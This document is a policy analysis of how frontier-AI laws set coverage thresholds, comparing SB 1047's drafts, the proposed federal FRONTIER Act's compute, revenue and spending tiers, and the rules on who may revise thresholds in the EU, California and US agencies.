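Whether a law joins its criteria with "or" or "and" affects which models it covers. The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 covered models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations or matched the performance of a 2024 model trained with that much compute. Under the final version, a model's training had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million.

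As *Legal Considerations* points out, the "or" guarded against under-inclusion and the "and" against over-inclusion.

The two versions would have covered nearly the same models in 2024, but their coverage would soon have diverged. Suppose 10^26 operations cost $120 million in 2024 and computing prices halve every two years. Suppose also that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls to a third each year, the lowest of the estimates given earlier.

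| Year | Lowest compute covered by the May version | Lowest compute covered by the final version |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^26 |

By 2028, the thresholds in the May and final versions would have differed by a factor of about 270. A model just above the May threshold would have needed only about $370,000 of computing, so the law would have covered many small companies, which supports the objection that it would stifle innovation. Under the final version, a developer could have trained a model with three times the original compute limit without having any obligations under the law.

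Under these assumptions, the state agency would have changed nothing by using its power to lower the final version's compute figure, because the $100 million floor would already have been the stricter condition, and the agency couldn't change that. Under an "and" rule, an agency that controls only one of the conditions can narrow the law but may be unable to widen it.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. That criticism fits the final version better than the May version, which would at least have covered small models with strong general performance.

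### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal attempt to combine criteria is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft they published in June. According to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, the draft placed its main duties on companies that had trained a frontier model and earned at least $500 million a year.

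The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new bill, has a compute threshold for everyone and two higher tiers for larger companies. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer. A model that uses 8 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning is therefore above the threshold. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data or the compute used for a teacher model.

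The company tiers count revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliates.

| Tier | Conditions | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 | A public report with each new model, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | A published safety framework, a yearly independent audit, registration, and regular reports on risks from internal use |
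| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation, which reports at least every six months |

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that roughly five companies are in the top tier. It praises the spending test for covering developers with modest revenue but enormous budgets. The test applies regardless of how a company records its spending, so a developer can't avoid it by listing chips as a long-term investment.

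The bill joins revenue and spending with "and", so a developer needs some revenue to reach the higher tiers. The hypothetical laboratory from the discussion of developer size has no revenue and spends $2 billion a year, or $6 billion over 36 months. It would have to report incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety framework or an audit until it earned more than $50 million.

The invented open-weight developer would also stay in the lowest tier. It would earn $240 million in three years, well above the $50 million condition, but its $900 million of spending would be just short of the $1 billion condition. If the rule joined these conditions with "or", both companies would be large frontier developers. So would almost every other developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and sold it, because $50 million over three years is a low threshold.

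Under the bill, the totals are recalculated on the first day of each month. A fast-growing developer would therefore move up a tier sooner than under the state laws, where the change comes only at the end of the calendar year. It would then have at least 90 days to publish its safety framework.

### Thresholds that can only rise

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years and publish the result.

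The criteria for this decision don't fit the limit on it. The House text tells the Under Secretary to set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes the rest. It lists improvements in algorithmic and hardware efficiency among the matters to consider, but more efficient algorithms are often a reason to lower a compute threshold.

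Suppose the least capable model that could cause a catastrophe takes 10^26 operations to train in 2026. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year, developers could train an equivalent model with 1.1 × 10^25 operations in 2028 and 1.2 × 10^24 in 2030. At each review, the Under Secretary would have evidence that the threshold was too high, but could only leave it unchanged or raise it. The developers of these models wouldn't have to report incidents unless they had also trained a model above the threshold.

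The same threshold limits the bill's emergency power. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A distilled model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model under the bill, so on that wording the Secretary could not use this power against it, even if it posed the same danger as the model it was distilled from.

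If officials can raise the thresholds but not lower them, a company below the thresholds can plan without worrying that an official will bring it under the law, and Congress keeps the decision to extend the duties to more companies. Inflation is a good reason to raise the revenue and spending thresholds. The number of models above a fixed compute threshold is also growing, and many of those above 10^26 will eventually be ordinary products.

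*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* asks the sponsors to reverse the power, so that the Under Secretary could lower the compute threshold but not raise it. The Under Secretary could then cover efficient dangerous models, but could not exempt the growing number of harmless ones. A power to move the threshold in either direction would fit the bill's criteria better than either version. Even then, a single compute threshold could not cover a dangerous model at 10^25 and exempt a harmless one at 10^26. The Under Secretary would need a second test, which the bill gives no power to add.

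### The bill's prospects

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee on 23 July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and that Congress could combine the bill with other parts of the June draft for a possible floor vote in December.

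The two sponsors have since taken different positions on state laws. The introduced bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal one does. Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed.

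*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by the start of December. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. None of the changes it describes concerns the compute threshold or the power to raise it.

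If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers from January. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), this should give them a new chance to regulate AI, possibly with help from some Republicans, but President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry.

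### Who can change a threshold

The EU, California and the FRONTIER Act give the job of updating to different bodies.

| Law | Who changes the compute figure | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, through a delegated act | Up or down | When technology makes it necessary |
| California's SB 53 | State legislature, with recommendations from the Department of Technology | Up or down | Recommendations every year from January 2027 |
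| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Under Secretary of Commerce, by regulation | Up only | Review at least every two years, and at least 180 days before a change takes effect |

A delegated act is a rule that the European Commission makes under a power in EU legislation. It takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The Commission's power to make these rules also covers benchmarks, which gives it more freedom than the Under Secretary would have.

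The Commission has had the power to change the threshold since August 2024, but the threshold was still 10^25 in the summer of 2026, despite calls for an update. Because a legal power to change a number quickly may go unused, it helps to set a fixed review date, as the FRONTIER Act does. Officials then have to justify leaving the number alone.

California's method is slower. The Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions of "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", but the legislature has to pass a new act to adopt them. A California statute normally takes effect the January after it passes, so a recommendation made in January 2027 would probably not change anyone's duties before January 2028. The advantage is that elected legislators decide who is covered, and they can replace compute with another measure.

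### Limits on American agencies

A US federal agency that wants to change a definition normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to them and publish a final rule. It must usually wait another 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. *Legal Considerations* reports that the process up to the final rule takes several months to several years. White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months.

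If an agency took a year to complete a rule and then waited the 180 days that the FRONTIER Act would require, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about fivefold, again assuming a threefold fall each year. The agency would need to base the threshold on the compute expected to be needed when the rule takes effect, not when it is proposed.

Agencies can skip some steps for "good cause". The Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2023. Congress can also set deadlines or shorten the comment period, although comments sometimes reveal mistakes in a proposed definition.

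Courts can also reject an agency's definition, and this became more likely in 2024, when the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. That doctrine had required courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, and they give the agency's view weight only as far as they find it persuasive.

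*Legal Considerations* gives the example of a federal energy law that covers a "small electric motor". In 2010, the Department of Energy defined this as a motor of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower weren't small. The court upheld the rule because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's definition reasonable. Today, a court would choose the interpretation it considered more faithful to the statute, unless it found that Congress had given the department authority to write the definition.

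The same problem could affect a federal law modelled on SB 1047's May version. An agency might announce each year how much compute a developer needs to match a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. If the statute didn't explicitly authorise the agency to set that figure, a developer could challenge the figure in court.

Congress can largely avoid this by writing the authority into the statute. The FRONTIER Act does so for increases in its thresholds, and it also requires the Under Secretary to write criteria for when a modification to a model is substantial. But an official authorised to change only the compute figure could not switch to a different test if training compute stopped being a good guide to capability.

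A very broad authorisation carries other legal risks. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its rules. Courts currently accept even vague guidance, but the Supreme Court may become stricter. Under the newer major questions doctrine, courts also expect clear authority from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic and political importance. A statute is probably safest if it names the measures an agency may use, states the harm they are meant to track and lets the agency raise or lower the thresholds.

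### Accuracy against simplicity

California's 2025 expert report on frontier AI recommends combining training compute with other measures for most purposes. It considers compute the most attractive threshold among those based on the cost of developing a model. It considers thresholds based on risk evaluations and on a model's observed effects promising but difficult to apply. It also advises legislators to provide for changing a threshold's value and for replacing the measure if it stops working.

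Combining tests has a serious drawback, because every added condition gives companies and regulators something else to measure and dispute. To find out whether it belongs in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, a developer has to know whether its compute is above 10^26, which later training counts, which companies are its affiliates, and which salaries and chip purchases are attributable to AI development. If it has a 90% chance of a clear answer to each of these four questions, independently of the others, it has only a 66% chance of clear answers to all four.

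This overstates the difficulty for most companies. Under an "and" rule, a company that clearly fails one criterion is not covered and doesn't need to check the others. A start-up that has never trained a model above 10^24 operations doesn't need to work out who its affiliates are. The disputes will mostly involve large developers, which can afford lawyers and accountants.

An "or" rule places a heavier burden on small companies. To prove it is exempt, a start-up has to show that it meets none of the criteria, which may require a costly evaluation of its model's abilities. A legislature could reduce that burden by having the regulator pay for the evaluation or letting the start-up assume it is exempt until the regulator notifies it otherwise.

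The wording of a test can also cause more trouble than the number of tests. A company could have checked the two figures in SB 1047's final version more easily than it could have judged what performance one could "reasonably" expect, as the May version required. It is harder still to predict which models the EU will designate, because its criteria are unweighted.

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider this problem in its yearly review. Besides federal and international thresholds, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training or release that the law covers them, how complicated it is to find out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It therefore has grounds to reject a more accurate definition if companies would struggle to apply it.
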